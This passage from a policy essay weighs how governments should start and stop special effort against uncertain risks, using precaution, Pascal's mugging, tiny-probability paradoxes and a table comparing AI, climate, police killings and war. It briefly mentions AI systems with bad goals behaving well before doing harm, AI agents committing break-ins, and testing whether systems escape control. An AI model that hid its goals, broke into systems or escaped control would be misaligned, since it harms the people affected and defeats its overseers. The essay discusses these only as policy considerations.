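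WHO's method works once an outbreak has begun. It could catch an engineered pandemic early, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing the first infection. AI has no equivalent of the 42 days, because nobody knows how long a system with bad goals might behave well before doing harm.

### Precaution when nobody can calculate

HSE does have a policy for hazards it can't measure, based on the precautionary principle. The version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. HSE applies the principle when it has good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. The reason can be that the hazard resembles others known to be dangerous, or that experts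 have a sound theory of how it would cause harm. Inspectors then construct a credible scenario and regulate as if it were true, for example by treating a chemical suspected of causing cancer as a known carcinogen.

This threshold suits existential risk better than a numerical band because it requires a plausible route to harm but not past victims. Its weakness is that acting and not acting may both carry serious dangers. A world government, for example, might prevent extinction but impose a permanent tyranny. Someone who guards against only one of these dangers is choosing to ignore the other.

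The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) draws on Rawls to try to define when precaution makes sense. It recommends the option with the least bad worst outcome if people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain above that worst outcome, and find the other options' worst outcomes unacceptable. The outcomes must also be realistic, so that no one can justify a policy with a far-fetched scenario.

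Letting outside evaluators into AI companies probably meets these conditions, because people would give up little. A long ban on better AI meets them only for people who don't expect much from the technology. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might help cure could gain a great deal from it. Gardiner's conditions therefore don't settle the argument about a ban, but they do show that the two sides need to argue about how much people would give up.

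### Very small probabilities

Multiplying probability by stakes has a well-known weakness. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Bostrom develops an idea of Yudkowsky's about a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more than it contains. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. By this rule, Pascal should hand over the wallet if the mugger promises anything worth more than $100 trillion, and the mugger can promise as much as he likes.

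One answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a cut-off in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019), but sets his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is too low to stop Pascal from handing over his wallet in the example above.

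Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would justify keeping the wallet, but it would also justify driving without a seat belt, since the chance of dying on any one journey is far lower than that. If a factory had 10,000 separate faults, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an explosion, its managers could use the cut-off to ignore every fault, even though the factory would have a 39% chance of blowing up. If people use a cut-off at all, they should apply it to a whole policy rather than to each small part.

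Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024) that every policy on this subject has problems. A chain of trades shows why. Suppose a dying woman is certain to live one more good year. She can swap this for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts her chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer, though she would live 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years if she did.

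If she accepts all the trades, she is reckless, because she has given up a certain year for almost no chance of anything. If she stops somewhere, she is timid, because she turns down ten times as many years to avoid a tiny drop in probability. If she approves of each trade but rejects the whole series, her preferences are inconsistent, because she prefers each ticket to the one before but prefers the first to the last. Every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of these three faults.

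Most disputed estimates of existential risk are far larger than this. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, for example, is well above Buffon's cut-off. Tiny probabilities matter more when someone multiplies a 1 in 100 million reduction in risk by a hundred trillion future lives. A government can avoid most of the difficulty by counting only people now alive. With at most 8 billion lives at stake, a one in a trillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than a hundredth of a life. This approach is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because the size of the future population makes no difference to the calculation.

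It also helps to ask where a small probability comes from. Astronomers can support a one in a million chance with calculated orbits. Pascal says one in a trillion only because he is reluctant to call anything impossible, and the mugger could get the same figure from him for any invented promise.

### A rule for any problem

A government could combine the best parts of these methods in one rule for starting and stopping special effort. Before it starts, officials should explain how the problem would cause harm and have outside experts check the explanation, which would exclude threats like that of Pascal's mugger. They should then propose a specific policy and show that it would save more lives than it would lose, including those the same money could have saved elsewhere.

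Officials can use a threshold without agreeing on the size of the danger. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety research would remove 1% of the risk of extinction, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Someone who puts the risk at 3% would expect the research to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3,300, while someone who puts it at 0.38% would expect about 1 in 26,000. Both figures exceed the 1 in 32,000 needed to do better than bednets, so both people can support the project. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would rise to 1 in 3,200, and the sceptic should refuse while the other would be close to indifferent. Both still have to accept the 1% figure, which is a guess.

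When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, it may be best to pay for better information. For example, a measure might cost $100 million and bring benefits of $500 million if the danger is real. If there is a 20% chance that it is, the measure breaks even on average. A $10 million study that showed whether the danger is real would let the government buy the measure only when it is needed, for an average gain of $70 million. This reasoning fails if the danger could strike before the study ends.

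Measures that are harder to reverse or that restrict people more should also require stronger evidence, just as astronomers issue a warning at a 1% chance of an asteroid impact but wait for 10% before planning on the ground. The rule covers only special effort, not what the state already owes to people whose rights it has violated.

At the start, officials should also name an observation that would lower their concern, specific enough for opponents to agree on whether it has happened. Forty-two days without a new case is specific enough, but Val's proposal to reconsider if 2028 "feels basically like it does today" is too vague. The observation should also be likely if the danger is small and unlikely if it is large, so a thorough search that finds nothing is better evidence than a quiet year. HSE gives some weight to a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough search, though it doesn't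 treat absence of evidence as evidence of safety.

It is harder to decide when to stop a measure that works, because the result can look the same as if the danger had never been real. Officials should therefore distinguish between ending an emergency and ending all precautions. After the last natural case of smallpox in 1977, experts searched for two more years before they certified that the disease was gone. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, but some kept stocks of vaccine in case the virus returned.

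Any effort needs a review date even if nothing changes, and the date should come sooner for a fast-moving danger than for one that develops over decades. If the effort includes exceptional powers, they should lapse on that date unless a legislature votes to renew them. The yearly deadline on emergency powers in the United States has achieved little because presidents can extend it themselves.

The reviewers' income and reputation shouldn't depend on how serious the problem looks. Staff at an AI safety charity may lose funding if the danger looks small, and staff at an AI company may lose money if it looks large. Most experts have some interest in the answer, so a government may have to include people with opposite interests and publish their disagreements. Independent checks also help. Three centres separately calculated the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4 and compared their results, so a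 mistake at one centre was less likely to cause false alarm or false reassurance.

People who want to do nothing should meet the same conditions. They should say what would change their minds, when they will look again and who will judge. If shuttle managers had decided before the first flight that damaged seals would count as a warning, they would have found it harder to accept the damage later.

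### The rule applied to four problems

The table applies this rule to AI, climate change, killings by police in the United States, and war between states. Its thresholds are proposals, and people could reasonably choose others.

| | AI | Climate change | Police killings | War between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | Break-ins by AI agents in 2026; results of safety tests | Warming of about 1.55°C in 2024 | Over 1,200 deaths in 2024, by an unofficial count | At least 2,514 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025 |
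| **Guessed** | Chance of extinction; effect of safety work | Chance that warming leads to war or collapse | How many killings were unlawful; effect of reforms | Chance of a nuclear war between great powers |
| **When to start** | Research: now, if it beats other uses of the money. A ban: when outside teams confirm that developers can't control a system | Now, for measures that cost less than the damage they prevent | Investigation: after every death. Reform: when a force kills more often than similar forces | When a dispute brings troops or nuclear forces to higher alert |
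| **What would lower concern** | Outside teams try hard to make more capable systems escape control, and fail for two years | Net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero and warming stops | A complete count falls for three years, with fewer findings of unlawful killing | A ceasefire holds for a year, or inspectors verify cuts in weapons |
| **Review** | Every six months | Every five years | Every year | Every year, and after any close call |
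| **Who reviews** | Experts without shares in AI companies or grants that depend on alarm | Scientists and auditors outside energy firms and campaign groups | Investigators from outside the force | Analysts outside the armed forces and arms industry |

The warming figure comes from the World Meteorological Organization, and the Ukrainian figure comes from the United Nations human rights office, which counts only deaths it has verified. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which includes soldiers, estimated about 76,000 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2024. Officials have to rely on models for the future climate. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies. This projection is better founded than a guess about extinction because physicists can check their models against past warming, but the models don't predict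 how governments will behave in a famine.

AI has the weakest measurements for the outcome people fear most. The break-ins strengthen the case for testing and research, which need less evidence than a ban, but they don't give a probability of extinction. For engineered pandemics, a government could use the same column with different tests. Concern should fall if outside biologists, working with harmless organisms, repeatedly find that amateurs can't carry out the necessary steps even with the best available tools.

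In a war, governments should make separate decisions about the measured harm from the fighting and the guessed risk of nuclear escalation. A government can send aid to people under bombardment without estimating nuclear risk, but it needs at least a rough estimate to decide whether a concession that would calm a nuclear-armed rival is worth making. If a ceasefire lowers the number of deaths but leaves both sides' missiles on alert, officials should worry less about the fighting but just as much about escalation.

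Police killings are much easier to count than the chance of extinction is to estimate, yet the official American figures are poor. The FBI's data on the use of force comes from police departments that report voluntarily. *Fatal Police Violence by Race and State in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), a study in *The Lancet*, found that the government's death records missed more than half of the deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018. The count in the table comes from Mapping Police Violence, a research group that relies heavily on news reports.

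That count gives the average American a risk of about 1 in 280,000 a year, well inside the British band for tolerable risks. But the band is the wrong test for wrongful killings, which the state must investigate however rare they are. The count is still useful for judging whether reforms work. Congress could get a far better count by requiring every police force to report each death, which would cost very little compared with any of the programmes for preventing extinction.
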